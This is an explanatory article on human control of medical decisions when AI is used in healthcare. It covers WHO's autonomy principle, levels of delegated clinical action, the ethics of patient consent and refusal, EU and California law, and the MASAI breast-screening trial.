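# Human control over medical decisions when AI is used in healthcare

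## What the principle says and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) in healthcare is software that learns from data to do work that once needed a trained person, such as reading scans, estimating who will fall seriously ill, ranking patients by urgency, or suggesting a drug and a dose. Much of what it produces is advice, which a doctor or nurse can accept or reject. Some systems act on their own output, so a patient gets a result, a place in a queue or a prescription before any professional has looked at the case. Human control over medical decisions is the idea that people should keep the power to make, change and stop such decisions, however capable the software becomes.

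The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for health, turned that idea into an ethical principle in guidance published in June 2021. In September 2019, its Director-General had appointed a group of 20 experts in public health, medicine, law, human rights, technology and ethics, and WHO says the guidance took eighteen months of deliberation. Effy Vayena of ETH Zurich and Partha Majumder of India's National Institute of Biomedical Genomics chaired the group, and Rohit Malpani, a consultant, was the lead writer. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, reissued the text as *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2022). The guidance sets out six principles. The first is to protect autonomy, and the others ask for AI that serves people's well-being and safety as well as the public interest, is transparent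 and explainable, has someone accountable for it, includes people and treats them fairly, and is responsive and sustainable. WHO wrote it mainly for health ministries and cannot compel anyone to follow it, whereas the EU AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, is binding.

### The wording of the first principle

Section 5.1, "Protect autonomy", says that adopting AI can move decision-making from people to machines. The experts held that no extension of machine autonomy should undermine human autonomy. For healthcare, they took this to mean that humans should "remain in full control of health-care systems and medical decisions".

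Controlling an AI system is different from controlling a medical decision. A ministry or a hospital board controls a system by choosing which tools to buy, which patients to use them for, and when to withdraw them. A medical decision is a single choice about one patient. A hospital may select a program carefully, audit it every month and be able to switch it off, while the program sends out thousands of results that no doctor has read. The board clearly controls the system in that case, but it is harder to say whether anyone controls the decisions. The experts also did not specify which humans they meant, beyond writing that AI should help both medical providers and patients to make informed decisions.

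Under ITU's text, the amount of oversight can vary with the risk but "should always be meaningful". The experts explained this as effective, transparent monitoring of human values and moral considerations, which is hard to turn into a procedure. Their practical suggestions are more helpful. People can decide whether to use AI at all for a particular decision and vary how much discretion the human keeps, and developers can build systems that rank several options instead of returning one answer. None of these suggestions provides a way to tell whether someone has checked an output or merely signed off on it. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* finds the same gap in governance frameworks generally, which do not define how oversight should grow with a system's autonomy or what level of review is still meaningful. A workable definition of meaningful oversight is human review that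 can detect a wrong output and change the result. A doctor's review does not meet this definition if the doctor lacks the time or information to spot a mistake, or the power to act on it.

The experts also wanted clinicians to be able to override AI systems, that is, to reject or reverse an output, and they wanted the machine's autonomy to be "intrinsically reversible". A hospital can withdraw a system's permission to prescribe, but that does not undo the effects of a tablet a patient has already swallowed. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* concludes that human oversight is most useful before a high-consequence or irreversible action, and less useful as a nominal review at the end.

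The remaining parts of the principle cover consent and privacy. Doctors should make the use of machine learning in diagnosis, prognosis and treatment plans part of the consent process. For consent to be valid, a patient who refuses must not lose essential services, and neither governments nor companies may offer inducements to those who agree. These duties protect patients specifically. A doctor who fully controls an AI system but never mentions it to the patient meets only the requirement for control, not the one for consent.

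### "Full control" and the tasks a machine does better

The document's summary has a milder version, in which humans should remain "in control", without the "full". UN News' launch report, *WHO guidance on Artificial Intelligence to improve healthcare, mitigate risks worldwide*, also leaves the word out. This may just be loose drafting, and one word is weak evidence, but the guidance does contain both sides of a real disagreement about whether human control should be "full".

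In section 6.5, on autonomous decision-making, the experts accepted that people may give up some decisions. They wrote that letting AI make "specific, well-defined decisions" may be "entirely justified" if compelling clinical evidence shows that the system does the task better than a human. Their reasoning is based on harm to patients. Suppose a machine reads a test faster than a doctor, with greater sensitivity (it flags a larger share of the people who are ill) and greater specificity (it clears a larger share of those who are healthy). If a person must still decide, some patients will suffer or die avoidably and may get nothing in return.

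WHO asks for full human control of medical decisions but also allows machines to make some of them. These positions contradict each other if full control means that a person decides every case.

One solution is to apply "full control" to the system as a whole rather than to each decision. People choose the task, set its limits, check the results and can withdraw permission. Delegating is then a way of exercising control, much as a consultant who lets nurses adjust insulin by protocol still controls the ward. However, "full control" then no longer assures any particular patient that a person has looked at their case. The stricter reading does, but it leads to the avoidable harm described in section 6.5 and relies on the person actually checking.

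The experts did not settle on either reading, but they limited the concession. In discussing how to share scarce resources, ITU's text leaves critical life-and-death decisions to humans and includes a right for those affected to contest the outcome. The experts also thought medical AI was unlikely ever to become fully autonomous, and expected automation to work only under certain conditions or with a human as back-up.

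Later writers disagree about how firmly to reserve clinical decisions for people. Becker's Hospital Review's *Beyond the Exam* proposes "ethical redlines", areas of clinical decision-making that must stay under human authority whatever the AI can do. The American Medical Association leaned the other way in October 2026, with a framework under which clinical authority "should be earned through evidence" (Kallur, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*). The disagreement depends on why a human decision matters. If people should decide because they decide better, a trial showing that AI decides better could justify giving it the decision. *Beyond the Exam* argues instead that a system may perform like a physician without being accountable like one, a problem that a trial of accuracy cannot settle.

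### What autonomy meant before AI

In a footnote, the experts traced their principle to Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* built on the work of the philosopher W. D. Ross and added respect for autonomy to three other principles. They noted that this approach is influential but not universally accepted. The guidance has its own version of all four principles as basic moral requirements: avoid harming others, promote their well-being, treat them fairly, and respect their interest in making decisions about their own lives and bodies. The requirement of respect also means that a person should understand the nature and significance of a choice, how it affects their interests, and what the alternatives would probably lead to.

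Respect for autonomy in this older sense concerns patients and limits what doctors may do to them. The duties WHO sets out on consent and privacy keep that meaning. The demand that "humans" stay in control is broader because it includes doctors, whose power the older principle restrains.

WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024), guidance on large multi-modal models, keeps the six principles and still lists the protection of autonomy first. Large multi-modal models accept more than one kind of data, such as text and images, and can produce a different kind of output from the input. WHO includes in this category large language models (LLMs) such as ChatGPT, which are trained on text and answer questions in ordinary language. The principles now had to cover a different kind of technology. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved more than 500 AI models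 for clinical medicine, most of them for only one or two narrow tasks, whereas a general-purpose model can attempt tasks it was not trained for, and users may find uses for it that its makers did not expect.

That makes section 6.5 hard to apply, since its concession depends on a well-defined decision and on evidence about that decision. WHO responded by dividing responsibility among the developer, who builds the general model; the provider, who adapts it into a service; and the deployer, who puts the service to use and may be a ministry, a hospital or a single doctor. Governments are to set rules at every stage. The 2024 list of risks includes automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to miss problems it did not flag), loss of professional skill, and manipulation of patients who use the models directly. In those cases, there may be no clinician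 to override the model's output.

### Patient, professional and machine

Patient autonomy is a patient's ability to make informed decisions about their own care, free of pressure. Doctors also claim autonomy, meaning the freedom to use their professional judgement. *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* (Funer and Wiesing, 2024) examines the ethics of that claim when software supports the decision. The part of doctors' autonomy that matters most for WHO's principle is more clearly called clinical control, which is a health professional's power to decide, change or stop what a patient receives.

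Machine autonomy is how far a system can proceed without a person. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, on robots in clinical care, advises against reducing it to a single label. The paper separates several dimensions: what the robot can sense, plan and carry out; what the AI can recommend; how far the work runs without continuous human input; and who sets the goals, approves high-risk actions, overrides the system and remains accountable. A very capable machine may therefore have almost no authority.

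More autonomy for one party need not mean less for another. A doctor who dismisses the computer's advice and prescribes without consulting the patient keeps clinical control, but the patient gains no autonomy. A patient who understands a home device, chooses to let it adjust a medicine and can stop it at will may gain autonomy even as the doctor's control shrinks. WHO's experts were somewhat wary of that possibility. They wrote in ITU's text that some people may regard the physician's loss of control as a gain for patients, but that patients may instead surrender the decision to the technology, particularly if someone has presented it as having better insight into their health than a doctor.

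### Advice, action and the human in the loop

Decision support is software that gives a professional information or advice and leaves the decision to them. An autonomous system is software whose output takes effect without a professional approving that case first. The distinction doesn't depend on how sophisticated the software is. A simple rule that sends a "normal" letter to every patient whose blood test falls within a range is an autonomous system. An advanced diagnostic program is still decision support if it only shows its conclusions to a doctor.

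A human in the loop approves each case before anything happens, while a human on the loop watches the system and steps in on exceptions or after the fact. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a guide to medical AI that takes actions, identifies the delay between an action and its discovery as the safety variable to watch. Its example is software that submits a determination to an outside body on a hospital's behalf, so any error is already in that body's system before a clinician looks. A nurse who gets an alarm within a minute and a manager who reads the logs at the end of the month are both "on the loop", but the patient is much safer with the nurse, who can step in sooner.

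Delegation is permission for software to act within set limits without a person approving each case. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*) proposes a five-level scale that shows where delegation begins. The scale classifies a task and action within a specific workflow rather than a whole product, so the same program can have one level when it summarises readings and another when it sends a prescription. The level depends on whether the software has authority to carry out the action and whether a person must authorise it in each case. The description also includes how strongly the output influences the decision, how far its effects reach in time and how far its scope can adapt, but these do not determine the level.

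Suppose that a woman measures her blood pressure at home and the readings stay too high on her present dose. Applied to her prescription, the levels would look roughly like this:

| Level | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Charts her readings | Her doctor interprets the chart, chooses a drug and dose, and writes the prescription |
| A1, advisory decision support | Recommends a higher dose | Her doctor weighs the advice and writes whatever prescription seems right |
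| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepares the complete order for a higher dose | Her doctor checks it against her case, then releases, changes or rejects it |
| A3, bounded delegated action | Raises the dose and sends the order to the pharmacy, within fixed limits on drug, dose and type of patient | Clinicians set the limits in advance, take the exceptions and review results afterwards |
| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Runs her treatment for months, changing doses and drugs as she responds | Clinicians watch the overall results and can suspend the system |

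Liu and Liu call the line between A1 and A2 the action-enablement boundary. At A1 the doctor still has to write the order, while at A2 the software has already written it and approval may take a single click. Liu and Liu therefore require the authorisation to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. The delegation boundary is between A2 and A3. At A3 the software may act without anyone authorising that case at the time. A0 and A1 are decision support, A2 keeps a human in the loop, and A3 and A4 are autonomous systems with at most a human on the loop.

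Other classifications of clinical AI draw a line in much the same place. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* treats the move from advice to delegated execution as the critical step. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that Utah's draft rules of November 2026 separate systems that wait for a clinician's decision from systems that act before it. A real arrangement can fall on both sides of the line. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI act alone on some patients' cases and support clinicians on the others, which would put the same tool at A3 for one patient and at A1 for the next.

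People agree less about how far up such a scale medicine should go. *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026), from PHTI, a US institute that assesses health technology, also uses blood pressure as its example, with a four-level scale. PHTI places most commercial products on the lower two levels and holds that AI will not deliver its full value until systems reach the upper two, supervised and full autonomy. Paul Testa, chief health informatics officer at NYU, told MedCity News that hypertension is a clear case for full automation. Getting a patient to their target blood pressure can take six to nine months of small adjustments, each needing more contact with the health system, although the steps follow established guidelines and rely on objective home readings. These are good reasons to think the task is well defined, but section 6.5 also calls for compelling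 evidence that software performs it better than clinicians.

Liu and Liu regard greater autonomy as optional and think A1 or A2 may remain the right level. They also say their worked cases do not establish that the scale is reliable or that delegated action is safe. They want independent evaluators to test whether different people assign the same level to the same system.

If "full control" means that a person decides every case, WHO's principle permits nothing beyond A2. Section 6.5 would allow A3 for a narrow task supported by strong evidence. Support for A4 is hard to find in the guidance, because a system that revises a patient's treatment over many months is no longer making a specific, well-defined decision.

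## The patient's own control: values, consent, refusal and appeal

The usual argument from patient autonomy to human control of medical decisions has a problem, which is that it moves the decision from the patient to the clinician. Its premises are that patients should decide about their care by their own values, and that a clinician can take those values into account but software cannot. Its conclusion is that a clinician must decide.

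### Which decisions depend on a patient's values

*Computer knows best?* (McDougall, 2019) describes shared decision-making as the accepted approach in Western health services. The doctor contributes medical knowledge and the patient contributes values and circumstances, so two people with the same disease may rightly choose different treatments.

Patients' values matter in diagnosis as well as treatment. Hatherley (2024) notes in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* that a diagnostic program needs a cut-off above which it reports disease, and that patients differ in how much they mind false alarms and missed illness. Suppose a program estimates a 10% chance that a lump is cancer. One patient regards a missed cancer as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. For her, a biopsy is worthwhile once the chance of cancer passes 1 in 20, or 5%,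 because at that point 19 needless biopsies balance one missed cancer. Another patient dreads the procedure and regards a missed cancer as only four times as bad, so his threshold is 1 in 5, or 20%. In general, if a missed cancer is *r* times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + *r*). The 10% estimate therefore supports a biopsy for her and waiting for him, but a program with a fixed cut-off of 8% would flag both patients.

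A patient can choose among the options on offer or refuse them all, but cannot direct the whole process. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement*, which discusses UK law, points out that professionals decide how to process samples, which tests to run and which treatments to offer, partly because they oversee how the National Health Service (NHS) spends its money.

### A treatment list sorted by survival

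Much of the debate about software and values concerns Watson for Oncology, a decision-support program from IBM. Oncologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained it, and it drew on more than 300 journals and 200 textbooks. It took case details from the patient's record, prompted the doctor to check them, and listed treatments in green (recommended), amber (worth considering) and red (not recommended). It ranked the treatments by disease-free survival, roughly how long patients live without the cancer coming back. Doctors could also look up side effects such as vomiting and anaemia.

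A woman with advanced cancer might have two options. One would give her about fourteen months, many of them in hospital or sick from chemotherapy. The other, which she would prefer, would give her about eleven, mostly at home and well enough to see her grandchildren. A list sorted by length of life would still put the harsher treatment first, and she couldn't tell from the screen that someone had chosen longevity as the goal.

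McDougall argued that rankings like this threaten to bring back paternalism, with "computer knows best" in place of "doctor knows best". The values behind the list are generic and hidden, so doctor and patient may think the computer has worked out the right answer. The doctor can still discuss the patient's wishes once the list is on the screen, but in her view that is too late, because the patient's values should drive the ranking and here the patient can only react to it. The woman in the example would have to argue for an option ranked below the green one.

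A survival ranking is an unusual kind of paternalism. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* distinguishes soft paternalism, which means acting against the wishes of someone who lacks sufficient capacity or information, from hard paternalism, which means doing so to a competent and informed patient. The ranking does not quite fit either definition, because nobody overrides the woman's wishes and she may never learn that there was anything to object to.

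In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, Di Nucci replied that McDougall had criticised the wrong thing. He argued partly that Watson was machine learning and not AI, which matters little here, because a ranking by survival favours longevity whatever we call the technology. He argued more convincingly that advice differs from decisions, since Watson supplied evidence and the doctor and patient still chose together. Doctors have also always given patients ranked options, so the worry predates the software. He also thought that machine learning could handle the variety of patients' values, and was "definitely better placed than overworked oncologists" to do so.

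Di Nucci's last point is hard to reconcile with the distinction between advice and decisions, as he partly recognised. He ended by suggesting that including the patient's point of view might make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical. But Watson's advice was never purely medical. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* observes that regimens differ in how they trade longevity against comfort, so sorting them into "recommended" and "not recommended" already involves a value judgement.

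McDougall (2019) replied in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* that her argument was not "technoapocalyptic" and that such systems carry opportunities as well as risks. Her original paper had proposed "value-flexible" AI, which would use each patient's goals to rank the options. So both writers believed that software could respond to values, but they disagreed about whether those values belong inside the ranking. A tool could avoid much of the dispute by displaying survival, side effects and time in hospital separately, then letting doctor and patient reorder the list with weights they can both see. The evidence would not change, and the woman would know why her preferred treatment had moved to the top.

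The fault may also lie in how doctors use the tool. Hatherley accepts that software can have values built in. One of his examples, DreaMed Advisor Pro, recommends insulin doses aimed at tight control of blood sugar, although some patients would accept looser control to avoid dangerous lows. But he argues that a textbook can contain the same preference, and that the threat to autonomy is negligible if the clinician knows the tool's values and discusses the options properly. That condition is hard to meet if the values are hidden, as McDougall complained.

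Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, suggest a way to measure the effect. Researchers who study patient decision aids (leaflets and programs that explain the options) check for value-congruence, meaning whether the treatment a patient receives matches what the patient says matters most. The same check would work for Watson. If care clashed with patients' own goals more often when their doctors used a survival ranking, that would support McDougall's fear.

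Large language models further weaken the claim that software cannot handle values, because they can ask patients about their values in ordinary conversation. *Which AI doctor would you like to see?* describes a proof of concept in which OpenAI's GPT-4 imitated different models of how doctors talk with patients, but this falls far short of showing that real patients get care that suits them better. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* finds that the evidence supports only "cautious interest". It cites a systematic review of AI in collaborative care planning whose 39 publications were too varied for the reviewers to calculate an overall effect.

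Lozano (2026), in *Discursive Ethics as a Normative Foundation*, still reports the criticism that AI models are not sensitive to patients' values. That may well be true of most tools now in use, but the argument for clinical control depends on the stronger claim that software *cannot* take values into account, which the evidence does not support. If the insensitivity is a design fault, better software could fix it.

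### What the clinician adds

A good doctor can take a patient's values into account. She may have known the patient for years, and she can notice hesitation and ask why. *The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* sets out what this requires at a minimum. The doctor has to understand how the patient's condition affects the options, have grounds to trust the evidence, understand the trade-offs between benefits and harms, and explain them clearly enough for the patient to take part in the decision. An opaque program makes it harder for even a conscientious doctor to find grounds to trust the evidence.

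Many consultations give too little weight to patients' values even when no software is involved. McDougall quotes research which found that few health professionals consistently try to involve patients and even fewer adjust care to patients' preferences. Doctors also have their own thresholds and preferences. Whether a hurried oncologist or a well-designed program would take better account of a patient's values is therefore an empirical question, and the answer probably varies from clinic to clinic.

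Even if all three premises were true, they would show only that patients need a clinician's help to make decisions that reflect their values, not that the clinician should have the final say.

### A patient who prefers the software

A surgeon might recommend an operation for a man with slow-growing prostate cancer, while a program the hospital uses recommends regular monitoring. The man has read about the error rates of both, trusts the program more and chooses monitoring. The hospital offers it, so his choice requires nothing unusual of anyone. If the decision is his to make, he can follow the program as legitimately as he could follow a second surgeon. Operating on him without his consent would be unlawful, and pressuring him into surgery for his own good would be hard paternalism. If he instead believes the program is never wrong because he read that in an advertisement, the surgeon should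 correct him and then let him decide.

WHO's experts worried, in ITU's text, that when a doctor and a machine disagree there is no clear rule for deciding who is right, and that a patient who must choose between them may do so for reasons unrelated to the expertise of either. They also noted that nobody can change an algorithm's recommendation by reasoning with it. These concerns justify helping the man compare the two recommendations, but not taking the choice from him, since patients choose between human doctors for equally poor reasons.

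The program might instead recommend surgery that the surgeon thinks would harm the patient. He can refuse any treatment, but his autonomy does not oblige her to operate. She can decline because she has a duty to avoid harm and is responsible for what she does. Clinical control is justified here by safety and accountability, and it must be judged on evidence about those. Patient autonomy supports a separate set of rights, which patients could hold against both doctors and machines.

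### The right to be told

Box 4 of WHO's guidance, a case study by three legal scholars, describes an AI system that recommends a drug and a dose by a method the physician does not understand. The scholars want physicians to tell the patient from the outset why they are using AI. Physicians should also explain how it works as best they can, say what data it collects and who receives them, and admit weaknesses such as bias. Their main reason for recommending this is trust. Elsewhere in ITU's text, the experts conceded that hospitals are unlikely to volunteer this information and that there is no precedent for seeking consent to the technologies used in diagnosis or treatment.

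Hatherley rejects the duty to disclose, at least for decision support that does not go on learning after its release. He examines four arguments for it:

- **Risk.** Software can be biased or fail in a new hospital. Hatherley replies that a hospital should fix such a tool, narrow its role or stop using it. Disclosure would shift responsibility onto the patient who agreed to it. Nobody asks doctors to announce their own unconscious biases either.
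- **Rights.** Patients cannot refuse what they do not know about. This depends on a right to refuse, which he thinks too broad.
- **Materiality.** Doctors must disclose whatever is relevant to a patient's decision, and some scholars say that AI qualifies because many patients would choose differently if they knew. Hatherley answers that behaviour cannot settle what doctors owe. If patients in a homophobic society avoided gay doctors, doctors would still have no duty to reveal their sexuality.
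- **Autonomy.** An opaque tool may leave the doctor unable to explain a diagnosis. Telling the patient about the tool leaves the doctor just as unable to explain it.

His most general point, taken from the legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen, is that a doctor's judgement draws on half-remembered lectures, recent journals and her last 30 patients, and no one expects her to list these influences.

The comparison with lectures works only if the doctor has formed a judgement. When a program sends out a result that no professional has considered, the patient has no doctor's reasoning to rely on and is likely to assume, wrongly, that someone checked. Hatherley limited his argument to decision support, so it does not cover this case. He also dismisses patients' wariness of AI as an irrational bias, but Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues point out in *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* (2026) that patients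 from groups missing from a model's data may have good reason to doubt it.

He is right that telling patients only that AI was used does little. The woman with advanced cancer needed to know that the computer had ranked her options by survival, and that they could be ranked in other ways.

### The right to consent

A right to consent requires the hospital to get a patient's agreement before using AI, whereas a right to be told only requires it to inform the patient. WHO's experts left open whether using AI requires consent. In their view, it depends on whether AI raises any of the reasons for seeking consent, such as protection from harm, autonomy and trust.

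*AI-Enhanced Healthcare* argues that AI does not require a new model of consent. On this kind of view, a patient consents to an operation in light of its risks and alternatives, and the software that helped to plan it matters only if it changes those risks or alternatives. Temsah and colleagues also doubt that AI resembles a separate test or treatment. They compare it to a trainee's involvement in surgery, where patients have a recognised interest in knowing who takes a meaningful part in their care. The comparison is harder to apply when one language model summarises the notes, looks up the literature and suggests diagnoses, because it is then hard to tell whether the model is taking part in the patient's care or is just part of the hospital's ordinary equipment.

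One signature for all of these uses would show very little about what the patient had agreed to. Temsah and colleagues observe that patients may know a hospital uses a language model without knowing whether it tidied up the notes or influenced the diagnosis. Separate consent makes most sense for a use that the patient can identify and that changes something they would care about, such as a transfer of their records to an outside company or a decision that no clinician will review.

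### The right to refuse

The ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued in 2020 that patients should be able to refuse diagnosis and treatment planning by AI. Their reasons were that physicians have a role in helping patients form and act on their preferences, that AI can be biased and opaque, and that patients have a right to act on rational concerns about the future. For instance, a patient might reasonably fear that AI will come to control important institutions, and might not want to contribute to that. Their critic Hatherley distinguishes a weak version of the right, which covers only diagnosis and planning done entirely by software, from a strong version, which lets patients refuse any involvement of AI, even if a doctor makes the decision.

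Hatherley objects that rational concerns about AI do not establish a right to refuse it, since people have rational concerns about much of healthcare. Americans have long worried about managed care, in which insurers control costs by limiting treatment, but this does not give them a right to be treated outside it. Honouring every refusal would also take money from other patients' care, because hospitals would need a second set of equipment as manufacturers build machine learning into X-ray, MRI and ECG machines. Ploug and Holm accept that in such cases patients might only have a right to demand less AI.

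Refusal could also leave the patient worse off. Temsah and colleagues expect slower and less thorough reviews for patients who decline AI. They add that doctors who normally work with AI may lose the skill to manage without it, so care without AI could get worse over time. WHO's condition that patients who refuse must not lose essential services protects them from punishment, but if the tool improves accuracy, no rule can make a doctor without it as accurate as one who uses it.

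Under their own proposal, the strength of a patient's request depends on what she is asking for. It carries considerable weight if she wants the hospital to stop doing something, such as sending her records to an outside vendor or letting a program shape a major decision. A request for a completely AI-free service is harder to justify because it requires staff, time and equipment. The doctor should find out what worries the patient, say which uses she can avoid, explain the consequences and record what they agree. Many people who say "no AI" may have a narrower concern, such as privacy, which the hospital can address cheaply.

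These objections have much less force against the weak version of the right, which requires only that a person make the decision. Hospitals have to keep some staff who can do that anyway, in case the software fails. The right would still be expensive where a service adopted automation because it had no specialists.

### The right to contest

Contestation is a patient's right to challenge a decision and have a person reconsider it. WHO's experts included it for decisions about scarce resources. They also described the problem it addresses in everyday care: patients may feel unable to refuse a treatment because they cannot talk to or challenge the system that recommended it. In a separate 2020 paper, Ploug and Holm wrote that to contest an AI diagnosis, a patient needs information about the data the system used, its possible biases, how well it performs, and how the work was divided between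 software and staff.

Appeals take time, and many weak ones would delay care for everyone else. Doctors may also fairly say that patients can already ask for a second opinion. Unlike refusal, however, appeals do not require the hospital to run two systems side by side, because only patients who disagree with a result use them.

A patient can dispute a diagnosis without knowing that software produced it, but she may then take it to a second doctor who consults the same program and gets the same answer. For the second opinion to be independent, both she and the second doctor need to know what the first relied on. This is a better argument for telling patients about the software than any of the four that Hatherley rejects, and it doesn't require a general distrust of AI.

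### What the law grants

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. Where the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Even within these exceptions, an automated decision may use health data only with safeguards and either explicit consent or grounds of substantial public interest set out in law.

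Whether Article 22 applies depends largely on the word "solely". A program that changed a patient's prescription without approval would probably be covered, but Watson would not, because a doctor made the final choice. Under European data-protection authorities' guidelines, token human involvement does not exempt a decision, but a patient can rarely tell how carefully the doctor reviewed it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union widened the article in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, had given a lender a poor score for a woman, and the lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA would not reveal how it had weighted her data and said its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had no remedy, because the lender did not know how the score worked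 and SCHUFA could say it had not made the decision.

Hospitals also buy scores from outside companies. If staff nearly always follow a score that predicts who will benefit from intensive care, the score could count as the decision under the court's reasoning, even though a doctor signs the admission. The ruling was about credit, so a patient would have to persuade a court that the same reasoning applies to medical scores.

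*A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right not to be subject to automated decision-making* finds that neither the EU nor the Council of Europe explicitly recognises a patient's right to avoid automated medical decisions. It is also unclear whether a patient's right to adequate information obliges professionals to disclose the use of AI at each step. According to *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, a proposed EU Charter for Digital Patients' Rights would add a right to avoid such decisions and a right to meaningful human contact. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* explains that under UK law, patients may refuse treatment for any reason, including distrust of AI, but it is less clear whether they may stop a laboratory from using AI to analyse slides of their tissue.

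Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that relied on certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they must consider that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the article does not oblige anyone to reconsider the decision. The right applies to systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes those used for emergency triage, eligibility for public healthcare, and risk assessment and pricing in health insurance. A patient whom software placed low in an emergency queue could therefore demand an explanation. Most diagnostic software is classed as high-risk because it is a medical device, not because it is listed in Annex III, so a patient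 whose scan it misread could not demand an explanation under this article.

Ploug, Holm and colleagues argued in the *Journal of the Royal Society of Medicine* in 2025 that regulating AI by its level of risk is not enough, and that patients need rights of their own, such as a right to a second opinion. The gap in Article 86 illustrates their point, because the Act strictly regulates diagnostic software for its risks but gives patients whom the software misdiagnoses no right to an explanation.

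Since January 2025, California's law AB 3030 has required clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health to disclose this and tell patients how to reach a person. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt, as are messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed. The second exemption limits the duty to communications that no clinician has checked, where Hatherley's argument is weakest. However, the law does not define a careful review, so a nurse who approves forty drafts in ten minutes may remove the notice from all of them. The law also covers only AI-generated communications with patients, so it does not require doctors to mention that they consulted a program before choosing a treatment.

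### What patients say they want

*Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2021) reports on focus groups whose members wanted to choose whether AI was used in their care and to opt out if they felt strongly. They also wanted to dispute its recommendations and correct its mistakes, and they disliked relying on advice whose reasons they could not assess themselves.

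Townsend, Hodge and colleagues (2025), in *Cautious optimism*, collected interviews and long questionnaires from 20 people in the UK in late 2024. They sought out people whom medical AI might exclude or disadvantage, and 17 of the 20 placed themselves in at least one minority or marginalised group. To prompt discussion, the researchers described DAISY, a prototype robot that questions emergency patients, measures their vital signs and suggests next steps for a practitioner to approve. Participants were cautiously optimistic about medical AI, but all had concerns about its social effects. The harms they raised included loss of autonomy, and some feared that disability, language or cost would exclude people.

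Alves, Alhussein and colleagues (2025), in *Stakeholder Perspectives on Trustworthy AI for Parkinson Disease Management*, held four online workshops with 24 participants, including 11 people with Parkinson's disease and six health professionals. Participants saw human review of AI output as essential. The researchers recruited patients through the contacts of a project member with the disease and required them to have a basic understanding of AI. They acknowledge that this may have favoured people with a strong interest in the technology.

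Small samples like these can uncover people's reasons, but they cannot show how common a view is. In a larger web-based experiment, which Temsah and colleagues cite in support of disclosure, Park (2024) asked 1,000 people in South Korea how much various facts about a diagnosis would matter to them in deciding on treatment. They rated information about an AI tool as more important than the equivalent information about a human radiologist the doctor had consulted. The case was hypothetical, though, and people who rate a fact as important may still accept the treatment after learning it.

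In the focus groups, the UK interviews and the Parkinson's workshops, people said what they wanted, but none of these studies followed patients who had actually turned AI down. Temsah and colleagues call for research into how many patients want to decline AI, why, and whether their health suffers. Without that research, a hospital cannot tell a patient who asks to opt out how the choice is likely to affect her health.

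## When software makes the diagnosis

Suppose a program examines a woman's chest X-ray and outputs "no abnormality". If a radiologist sees this result beside the image, it is an opinion, and the radiologist still has to write the report. If the result goes into her record as the report, her doctor will probably look elsewhere for the cause of her symptoms. The program's output is the same in both cases, but it becomes a medical decision when it determines what happens to the patient next unless someone intervenes.

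By this test, a normal result is also a decision, and often a more final one than an abnormal result. A specialist usually examines the patient after an abnormal result and may find that the software was wrong, but usually nothing happens after a normal one. Humans are therefore least likely to catch the mistakes that leave sick people untreated.

Hospitals and clinics use diagnostic software in three main ways: to advise a person who reads every image, to determine how many people read an image, or to report a result that nobody has read.

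Advice is the most familiar of these. Queen Victoria Hospital (2026), part of England's NHS, has introduced a program that can identify up to 124 findings on a chest X-ray and helps set the order in which clinicians review the images. A clinician still reports each image, so the diagnosis remains a human decision, provided the clinician does more than follow the software. Advice can also improve results. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women, in which screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. About the same share of women in each group were called back for more tests.

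### One reader or two: the MASAI trial

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). Breast radiologists are scarce, and the great majority of mammograms show no cancer. The MASAI trial, led from Lund University, tested whether software could identify which mammograms needed a second reader.

The software, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score and marked suspicious areas on the images. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read the examinations with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores. About 90% of examinations went to a single reader, so every 100 women required about 110 readings instead of 200. That is a 45% cut, close to the 44% the researchers measured.

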